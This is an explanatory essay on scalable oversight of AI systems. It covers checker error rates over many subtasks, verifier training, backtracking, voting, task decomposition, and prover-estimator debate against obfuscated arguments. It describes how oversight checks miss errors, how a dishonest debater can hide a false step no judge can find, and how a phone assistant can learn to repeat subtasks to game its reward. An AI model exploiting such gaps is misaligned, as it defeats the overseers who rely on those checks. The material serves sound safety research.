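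MONA may also make the model less capable, because the model never learns from results that surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for existing systems, whose risks they considered limited, and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

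## How errors and labelling costs grow with the number of subtasks

Even a checker that policies can't exploit will sometimes accept a wrong output, and it has more chances to do so when a task has many subtasks.

### A worked example with 220 subtasks

An average book in the OpenAI experiment had about 220 subtasks. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy gets each subtask wrong 5% of the time, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the good ones. The policy redoes each rejected subtask until the checker accepts the output.

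Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and the checker accepts 10 of those. It also accepts 855 of the 950 good ones. About 1.2% of accepted outputs (10 of 865) are therefore wrong, and the chance that all 220 are right is:

(855/865)²²⁰ ≈ 8%

Without a checker, the chance would be about one in 80,000. A second check with the same error rates, making its mistakes independently, would raise it from 8% to about 56.5%. After k such checks, the odds that an accepted output is wrong are:

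(1/19) × (2/9)ᵏ

Before any checking, the odds that an output is wrong are 5% to 95%, or 1/19. Each check lets through 20% of wrong outputs and 90% of good ones, so passing a check multiplies those odds by 2/9.

| Independent checks per output | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Chance that all 220 are right | Outputs the policy must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.001% | 220 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 8% | 254 |
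| 2 | 0.26% | 56.5% | 285 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 88% | 317 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 97% | 353 |

The number of checks needed per subtask grows slowly with the number of subtasks. For at least a 90% chance of no errors, a task with 220 subtasks needs four checks per subtask, and one with 22,000 needs seven.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a redone output is no more likely to be wrong than a first attempt, that the checker has a usable pass mark, and that one error ruins the whole task. Real tasks can break all of these assumptions.

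### Checks that miss the same errors

If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance that all 220 outputs are right stays at 8%. Real checkers probably share some of their mistakes. Suppose half the wrong outputs that get past the first check would get past every other check too, and each further check catches 80% of the rest. The chance is then 18% with two checks, 19% with three, and 17% with four. The fourth check lowers the chance because it rejects 10% of good outputs, and redoing them can introduce errors that no check can detect.

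Before they pay for a second check, developers can measure this overlap by counting how many outputs known to be wrong both checks miss. Out of 100 such outputs, two independent checks would both miss about four, while two that overlap as in the example would both miss about 12.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, so a different kind of check may be more useful even if it is less accurate. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, describe a system that translates a solution into formal statements and checks them with the help of an algebra program and a logic solver. It averaged 74.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter process reward model. Both rely on language models, so their mistakes may still overlap, and the scores don't show how often they miss the same errors.

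Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. If one report in ten contained all the errors, 90% of reports would be flawless instead of 8%. The average would still be about 2.5 errors per report, so each flawed report would contain about 25 on average.

### What happens when outputs are redone

Redoing a subtask helps only if the policy can get it right. Suppose the policy always fails on the same 11 subtasks and never on the other 209. Its error rate is still 5%, but redoing the 11 only gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. The checker accepts a wrong output after five attempts on average. All 11 subtasks end up wrong, so the whole task always fails.

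A limit on attempts would help. If developers sent a subtask to a person after three rejections, the person would see about half of the 11 failing subtasks and almost none of the other subtasks. The number of rejections is useful information, and retrying without limit makes no use of it.

The calculation also assumes a checker that can accept or reject a single output, which a reward model trained only on comparisons can't do without calibration. Suppose developers instead use the same checker to choose between two outputs, picking at random when it gives both the same verdict. When exactly one output is right, the checker would choose it 85% of the time. About 1.7% of the chosen outputs would be wrong, and the chance that all 220 are right would be only 2%. The policy would also have to write 440 outputs instead of 254.

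### Why some tasks can survive errors

If a task can tolerate five wrong outputs out of 220, a single check is enough 96% of the time. Whether the task can tolerate them depends on what happens to an error after the checker accepts it.

Every step in a proof is necessary, so one false step leaves the conclusion unproved, and one wrong line can make a program fail. But a book summary leaves out most of what its leaf summaries contain. The leaf summaries can total about 25,600 tokens, while the final summary has at most 384, so most minor errors in the leaves probably never reach it. An error about a main character's death is much more likely to appear in the final summary.

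Errors can also cancel out. If a climate report adds up 20 emissions estimates of similar size, each with an independent error of about 10%, the total will be off by only about 2%. If all 20 estimates use the same wrong conversion factor, the error from that factor doesn't cancel.

Developers can therefore save money by checking some subtasks more than others. If an error would be fatal in only 20 of the 220 subtasks, one check gives a 79% chance that all 20 are right. A second independent check of only those 20 raises the chance to 95%. But someone first has to identify them, which may be difficult before the report exists.

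### How many examples a step verifier needs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many labelled solutions are enough to train a verifier that finds the first wrong step. They assume that training selects from H candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. If new solutions come from the same distribution as the training examples, the following number is enough:

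n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of solutions that the verifier may misjudge, and δ is the chance that training produces a verifier that misjudges more than that. With a million candidate verifiers, an ε of 5% and a δ of 1%, about 370 labelled solutions are enough. A thousand times as many candidates would require only about 140 more.

A similar bound covers many infinite sets of candidates. It grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bound for 220-step solutions is less than twice the bound for 20-step solutions. People would still need longer to label each 220-step solution.

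This guarantee no longer holds once a policy responds to the verifier. If the verifier rejects step 3, the policy may rewrite that step and try again, which produces solutions unlike those in the training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback can cause this distribution shift. In the example with 220 subtasks, suppose the checker catches 80% of errors in first attempts but only 40% in retries. The chance that all 220 are correct falls from 8% to 4%.

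They also analyse a stronger guarantee: for most problems, the verifier rejects every faulty solution, however unusual. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and developers supply all of them, the formula above still applies. If there are many correct solutions and developers supply one at random for each problem, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to H. With a million candidates, that could mean hundreds of thousands of examples instead of hundreds.

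Suppose there are 1,000 candidate verifiers, each of which rejects a different type of argument and accepts everything else. Only one type is faulty, and all the training examples are correct arguments. Each example rules out at most the one candidate that would reject it, so training has to cover almost every valid type before the faulty one is clear. A single example labelled as faulty would identify it.

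This is a worst case. If each candidate is defined by which of n axioms it allows, there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the requirement grows only in proportion to n. Questions about climate policy, however, have many good answers, and nobody knows whether good judgement about them has a similar structure. The example suggests that developers should save wrong outputs that the checker accepted, because they may be far more useful than additional correct ones.

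### Small errors over many steps

A wrong verdict affects only one output when subtasks are independent, but when each step builds on earlier ones, small errors in the scores can add up to a large bias. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study a policy that writes an answer one step at a time, guided by a verifier's estimate of how well each partial answer will turn out.

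In one of their examples, the policy writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is acceptable. The verifier always rules out c, but it overrates by 10% any partial string that ends in a, so the policy chooses a for 52.4% of letters instead of 50%. Over 220 letters, this adds about five a's, which is within normal random variation. Over 22,000 letters, it adds about 524, which is seven times the standard deviation. Every string is still acceptable, but long ones almost never look like unbiased samples. A verifier that slightly favoured optimistic sentences could similarly make a long report much too optimistic, even if no single sentence was wrong.

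In another example, the verifier's scores arrive one step late. The policy can't use them to choose the current step, so it does no better than it would without a verifier. But the scores do show whether the previous step was a mistake, which would help if the policy could go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that at each move either adds a step to the answer or deletes the latest one. The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability of writing it multiplied by the verifier's score for the longer answer. The weight for deleting is the score of the current answer. Suppose the current answer scores 0.8, but the answers one step longer score 0.2 on average. The chance of deleting is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. A high chance makes sense here because the lower scores suggest that the current answer was overrated.

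The paper proves that VGB can remove the bias if every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and a program can compute the final reward exactly. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square after a refinement, so an answer ten times as long could take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. That is still far less computing than generating whole answers until one is acceptable, which can take exponentially more as answers get longer.

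Both conditions are hard to meet. A program can test finished code by running it, but it can't compute the true quality of a climate report. A verifier also breaks the fixed-factor condition if it gives a dead end a positive score, because the true value of a dead end is zero. A second theorem doesn't need an exact final reward and requires only a limit on average errors. However, it guarantees only that VGB rarely makes good answers much less likely than they should be, and its bound on computing time grows with the fifth power of the length.

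The experiments were small. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the desired distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2). The two methods differed little on two other measures.

For a decomposed task, backtracking would mean reopening an accepted subtask when later ones go badly. This could help with a novel, where a misunderstanding in chapter 2 may become obvious only in chapter 9. It would help little with the questions about food waste and coordination between nations, because neither answer is evidence about the other.

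### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a very long chain of steps without a trained verifier. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

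Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced one move and the resulting arrangement of the disks. The prompt contained only the strategy, the current arrangement and the previous move. For every step, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability:

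1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

In the example with 220 subtasks, where p is 0.95, a margin of three votes would give a 97% chance that every subtask was right. This would take about 730 outputs and no checker. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of subtasks. At the same error rate, a 90% chance of success would require a margin of three votes for 220 subtasks and only six for a million.

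The system solved the puzzle without a single error. Splitting the puzzle into single steps was essential, because votes count only if they match exactly, and long answers seldom do. With a 5% error rate per step, a usable vote would cost about 160 times as much per step if each call covered 100 steps instead of one.

Errors were not completely independent. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two runs never got the same step wrong. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than they would have been if errors were independent. This was especially common when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced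 the overlap, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

The task was unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. All the steps were similar, each had one correct answer under that strategy, and a short prompt held everything the model needed. They also knew the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose the margin. They acknowledge that the experiment tests only whether a model can carry out a plan, not make one.

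Voting on the food-waste question would be much harder, because two good answers would almost never match word for word. The researchers suggest that a model could judge whether answers are equivalent, but that would bring back a learned judge and its errors.

Voting also fails if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 40% of answers are right, the right answer wins easily when the wrong answers are all different, but when they all repeat the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) analyses this effect for a fixed number of votes, and shows how to save calls by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the winner.

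### Labels grow with the kinds of subtask

The number of human labels needn't grow with the number of subtasks. It depends more on how many kinds of subtask the reward model has to judge. The subtasks in summarizing a book all involve shortening a text, which is probably why training on the first subtree was enough. Writing a climate report might involve finding figures, estimating costs, comparing policies and drafting recommendations, each with its own standard of quality.

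In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At 1.8 minutes each, as in the book experiment, 2,000 comparisons take 60 hours. If a project had 20 kinds of subtask and each needed its own 2,000 comparisons, labelling would take 1,200 hours, however many reports the project produced.

Developers also need labels to measure how well a checker works. If a checker catches 80% of wrong outputs, estimating that rate to within about eight percentage points takes around 100 wrong outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, people have to judge about 2,000 to find that many. Those judgments may cost as much as the training data. A catch rate measured on one kind of subtask also may not hold for another.

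Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the catch rate. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model judge 1,152 steps, of which 11.2% were wrong. The model judged about 79% of the steps correctly, but accepting every step would have scored 89% while catching no errors. The model must have rejected at least 11% of the correct steps, even if it accepted every wrong one.

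They also sampled ten explanations and verdicts for each step and measured how much the verdicts varied. Given one right and one wrong verdict, this measure rated the wrong one as less certain 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Developers could use it to decide which verdicts people should review, but it would miss many errors.

When steps depend on earlier ones, the checker also has more to read. If it rereads all the earlier steps each time, it reads 24,310 steps in total for a chain of 220. Zhou and Zhang found that almost every conclusion in their formal solutions depended on at most four earlier statements. If a checker received only those, the total would be at most 880. However, a person or program would have to identify the right statements, and leaving one out could make a correct step look wrong.

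### Transfer to harder and different subtasks

A reward model can check several kinds of subtask if the same signs of quality apply to all of them. A model trained to detect arithmetic mistakes may work on both cost estimates and emissions totals, but it has no obvious way to assess whether a recommendation gives enough weight to political difficulty.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained on easy problems could judge harder ones. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark and tested them on all five levels. Weighting the votes among many sampled answers by the reward model's scores gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5.

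Reinforcement learning helped much less on the hard problems. The test included 262 of them, calculated from the reported percentages. One policy solved 32 before reinforcement learning and 39 after training with the reward model on questions from all levels. It solved 37 after training only on easy questions, with rewards for correct final answers. With a different training algorithm and dataset, adding the hard questions reduced the number solved from 42 to 28. The reward model was useful for choosing among answers to harder problems, but these results provide little evidence that it could teach a policy to solve them.

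Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model and an outcome reward model on introductory problems, then tested them on 300 problems at job-interview level. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs solved 10.7%, compared with 3.3% for a single random sample and 6.0% for the model's most likely program. The same method solved only three of 100 competition problems. The base models date from 2023, so these scores are out of date, but the difference between selecting answers and training on scores is still relevant.

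Stronger verifiers also do worse on harder problems than on easier ones. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model that Zhou and Zhang used for comparison scored 87.3 on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, 80.6 on the MATH problems, and 71.1 on the hardest group. A developer who tested it only on easy subtasks would overestimate how many errors it catches in difficult ones.

There is less evidence from outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model beat a majority vote on exams that included physics and chemistry, but the questions in those subjects had definite answers and involved a lot of calculation, so they resembled the training problems more than a question about policy would.

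Agents that use tools are harder to check, because their steps include searches, commands and file changes as well as reasoning. The verifier that Fan and colleagues trained on outcomes in 2026 found the first error in only about half of agent records. This isn't directly comparable to the 80% catch rate in the example, because locating the first error is harder than noticing that something is wrong. But if a checker caught only half the wrong outputs, the chance that all 220 subtasks were right would fall from 8% to about 0.2%. To also catch omissions, developers would need to label what an agent should have done as well as which of its actions were wrong.

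## Whether good parts make a good whole

The calculation with 220 subtasks assumed that the whole task succeeds whenever every subtask does. This assumption can fail even with a perfect checker. People can correctly approve every part and still end up with a bad report or summary.

### How a whole can fail when its parts are good

A subtask may lack context. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only one passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only that passage could easily approve the summary. Giving the model and the labeller the whole chapter would probably prevent this error, but every judgement would take longer.

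The context that matters may also come later. Early in a mystery novel, the gardener might borrow a key. A summary of that chapter could reasonably leave the key out, but 27 chapters later it turns out to have opened the murderer's door. By then the summaries contain no record of the key, so someone would have to go back to the early chapter knowing how the book ends.

A theme can be spread so thinly through a book that no summary of a single passage includes it. Wu and colleagues mention small details that together imply growing love or resentment. Suppose 60 of a book's 200 passages each contain one cold remark between two sisters. Every leaf summary can reasonably omit the remark, and the final summary will then miss the resentment. The labelling instructions generally penalised including minor details, so labellers who followed them carefully would have helped to remove the theme. Asking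 about the sisters in every passage would recover it, but someone would first have to suspect it was there.

A decomposition can also leave out a question. Suppose a climate report has one subtask on planting forests and another on growing crops for fuel. Both answers are accurate, but both plans need the same land. The question of whether there is enough for both is easy to miss because no subtask covers it.

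Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to split books better than their fixed program did. This might prevent some of these failures, but they doubt it would solve the problem of themes that are spread throughout a book.

### Judging a part against its input or against the original

In the book experiment, labellers judged each composition only against the summaries it combined. If a leaf summary wrongly reported a marriage proposal, a chapter summary that repeated the error counted as accurate.

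This rule limited how much the labellers had to read, and the model didn't lose reward for repeating an error it couldn't detect. But during training, nobody compared a book's final summary with the book. This may partly explain why whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any kind of subtask. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors accumulating from level to level. Lost themes and missing context would also lower the ratings, which don't separate these causes.

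The researchers describe an alternative in which labellers judge each summary against the part of the book it covers. Labellers would use the lower summaries only as an aid, and could consult the original text when a summary was confusing or contradictory. The reward for the final summary would then measure how well it described the book. This is closer to recursive reward modelling as Leike and colleagues proposed it.

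Wu and colleagues liked this design but didn't use it, because their models couldn't process enough text at once, the software would have been more complicated, and the labellers' work would have been harder. Reading the 10 to 13 passages behind a first composition would have taken 25 to 33 minutes, roughly twice as long as a set of three comparisons took. For the final summary, the labeller would have had to read the entire book.

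Looking up only the doubtful claims would take much less time, but labellers would have to notice that a claim was doubtful. They would check a claim that a dead character attends a wedding, but they probably wouldn't check a plausible one, such as a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel.

The reward model would also need access to the original text, which longer context windows now make possible. Otherwise it would learn from verdicts without access to the reasons for them.

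### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the examples so far, a person with enough time could find the problem by reading everything. For some arguments, however, even an expert who knows the conclusion is false can't find the faulty step.

Someone defending the false claim that 8,051 is prime could split it into two subclaims, that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and that it has none from 46 to 89. These ranges are enough because a composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root, here about 89.7. The second subclaim is false because 8,051 = 83 × 97, which a computer can find immediately.

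A standard test quickly shows that the product of two random primes, each hundreds of digits long, isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If the defender splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains none, one of these subclaims is false and nobody can tell which.

A checker with no further information should give each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. A reward model that scored them separately could therefore approve all 1,000. It might give the same scores to an honest argument made of 1,000 difficult but true subclaims.

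Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It affects debates between AI systems when the debaters repeatedly split a claim and the judge sees only one path through the resulting tree of subclaims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Debaters could instead write out the complete argument so that an opponent could quote any part of it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own computation is short.

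### Assigning probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. After the estimator has given a probability for the original claim, each round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
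2. The prover splits the claim, and the estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The rules compare the estimator's earlier probability with the one its new answers imply. The prover gains if it named the direction of the difference correctly and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new answers.

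Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 60% chance, and the prover marks this as too low. If the estimator's answers about the subclaims imply 90%, the prover gains 0.3 times that round's weight on average. If they imply 50%, it loses 0.1 times the weight. An estimator that gives false but consistent answers can make an honest prover lose early rounds. Later rounds have larger weights, so the prover can recover those losses when human judgement exposes the false answers.

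Suppose the prime-number argument is now split into ten ranges. The estimator can estimate that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without rejecting any particular subclaim, which a checker that scores each part separately can't do. If the prover chooses a range that contains no factor, the 90% estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, the error is only 1 percentage point, so the prover gains little.

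Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward for false claims close to zero without using vastly more computation than the prover. This holds even if nobody can answer the subclaims. An honest prover can win with a true claim only if it can answer every subclaim that could come up and the argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten necessary steps and one step chosen at random is wrong, each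 step has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

The protocol may reject a true claim if every available argument for it is unstable. It is therefore better suited to a claim supported by many studies, such as an estimate of how much food households waste, than to a forecast that is right only if ten assumptions all hold.

Stability also affects how strong the training signal is. In a tree of depth d, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). At depth 3, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000, so each split has to have few subclaims.

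The original proof contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability. The result is still theoretical. It assumes that human judgement is right about the final subclaims. It proves that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. It mitigates the obfuscated arguments problem but also rejects some good arguments.

### Whether people can recognise a useful split

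Because the choice of subtasks matters, developers might ask people to compare decompositions and train a reward model on their choices. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether this would work. The study had 30 programmers repair faulty programs written by GPT-4. In some versions, a model had split the program into functions, with a description of each one's subtask, while trying to keep the program's behaviour the same.

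They measured a decomposition's usefulness, or assistive value, by how quickly and how far people could improve the program:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

For example, suppose two programs each pass 40% of their tests, and people have 30 minutes to repair each one. If the first takes 10 minutes to repair fully, its value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the second takes 20 minutes, its value is 18.

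Good decompositions helped people repair many more programs. With help from a model that had learned from earlier repairs, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, compared with 30.0% for the undivided versions. Experts improved from 56.7% to 90.0%.

But three programmers who compared pairs of decompositions without trying to repair the programs couldn't tell which would help more. Their majority choice matched the measured usefulness 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A standard measure of code complexity did about as badly, at 48.4%. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% after seeing a few examples based on real repairs.

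This is a serious problem for training a reward model on preferences between decompositions, because those preferences may contain almost no information about usefulness. People can judge two short summaries by reading them, but they may have to use a decomposition before they can judge it. The study covers only one kind of task, and Wen and colleagues didn't test errors designed to escape people's notice. Their results still support recording how well people do with each decomposition instead of asking which one they prefer.

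A split that helps people check work may not help a model do it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write programs in decomposed form from the start, it solved 16.7% of 120 problems, compared with 18.3% when it wrote them normally. The difference is only two problems, but the average share of tests passed also fell, from 41.5% to 37.4%. Developers may therefore do better to let a model finish the work and then split the result for checking.

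### Rewarding useful decompositions

Two methods from 2026 use results from the whole task to train a model to split tasks. *PCTD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies phone assistants that divide a request into subtasks and use each one to search for a suitable software tool. If the only reward is the quality of the search results, the assistant can learn to repeat subtasks to get better matches.

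Zhao and colleagues combine two other rewards. One compares the assistant's split with a human reference, using the difference between their scores from a reward model:

preference reward = σ(score of the model's split − score of the reference split)

This anchors the score just as subtracting the score of a human answer does. The other is a counterfactual reward for how much splitting the request improves the search over using the original request. If the original request gives a search quality of 0.60 and the split request gives 0.75, the assistant gets credit for the difference of 0.15. Its reward also rises if only the split request finds every necessary tool, and falls if only the original request does.

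Both rewards helped, especially with tools the assistant hadn't seen in training. Search quality is measured here by NDCG@10, which reaches 100 when the right tools are ranked first:

| Training rewards | Familiar tools | Unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and counterfactual | 91.19 | 82.74 |
| Counterfactual only | 90.65 | 78.59 |
| Preference only | 89.04 | 77.29 |

Without the preference reward, the rate of repeated subtasks was 5.24%, compared with about 0.7% for the full method. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings, because a comparison with a reference can reveal repetition or a missing request even if people can't predict which of two reasonable splits will be more useful. But the method needs a reference split and a list of the correct tools for each training request, which would be hard to provide for climate reports.

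Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train a model that delegates subtasks to copies of itself. Their method, SERA, rewards each act of delegation by its coverage:

coverage reward = success of the whole task × (leaves under this delegation / all leaves)

If a tree has eight leaf subtasks, a delegation that led to four of them earns 0.5 when the whole task succeeds and nothing when it fails. The model also writes a rubric for each subtask before a copy of itself starts work, then uses the rubric to score the result. To train the model to write good rubrics, the researchers compare several attempts at the same subtask and reward rubrics that score the verified successes above the failures.

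SERA was tested with a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of simulated tasks. In the crafting tasks, a program can check every subtask separately. In the coordination tasks, agents share resources and depend on each other's work. In the baseline, a program or another model gives each subtask a right-or-wrong reward.

| Training method | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.9% | 51.9% |
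| Untrained rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained rubrics and coverage reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The coverage reward added 4.8 points on the coordination tasks and lost 0.5 on the crafting tasks. This fits the idea that choosing a good split matters most when subtasks depend on one another. However, the 65.1% is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Adding the coverage reward to the baseline didn't help on either set.

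The reward also measures how much work was delegated, not whether the split was sensible. Its formula would give full coverage for passing the entire task to a single copy, if the task succeeded. A program could check the final result in both experiments. Lyu and colleagues leave to future work the tasks whose final result can't be checked exactly.

### When approving the parts is enough

Checking the parts can replace checking the whole when each part's input contains everything needed to judge that part, the parts cover the entire task, and a known rule determines the quality of the whole from the quality of the parts. The Towers of Hanoi experiment met all three conditions, so getting every move right guaranteed a solution.

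When the task is to add up 20 emissions estimates, good parts nearly guarantee a good whole. The total is right if every estimate is right, the list is complete, and no source appears twice, but someone has to check for duplicates.

The whole needs a separate check when parts compete for the same land or money, when later parts change the meaning of earlier ones, or when quality depends on overall emphasis. Novels and policy recommendations usually meet at least one of these conditions. Software often does too, because two functions can each pass their own tests but fail when they run together. If nobody can find the faulty step in an argument, even reading the whole argument may not help, and the checker needs independent evidence about the conclusion.

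Developers can review a random sample of finished outputs to look for serious faults that subtask checks can't detect. Suppose reviewers always recognise such a fault when they see the whole output. If 30% of outputs have one, reviewing ten gives a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty output. If the outputs are books that take 12 hours each to read, reviewing ten takes 120 hours. If only 5% are faulty, a 95% chance of finding one requires reading 59 books, which takes about 700 hours.

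Finding the fault once may be enough to improve every later output. Once developers notice that the forests and fuel crops need the same land, they can add a subtask that compares the land required with the land available. People can then check the subtask's answer without rereading the whole report.
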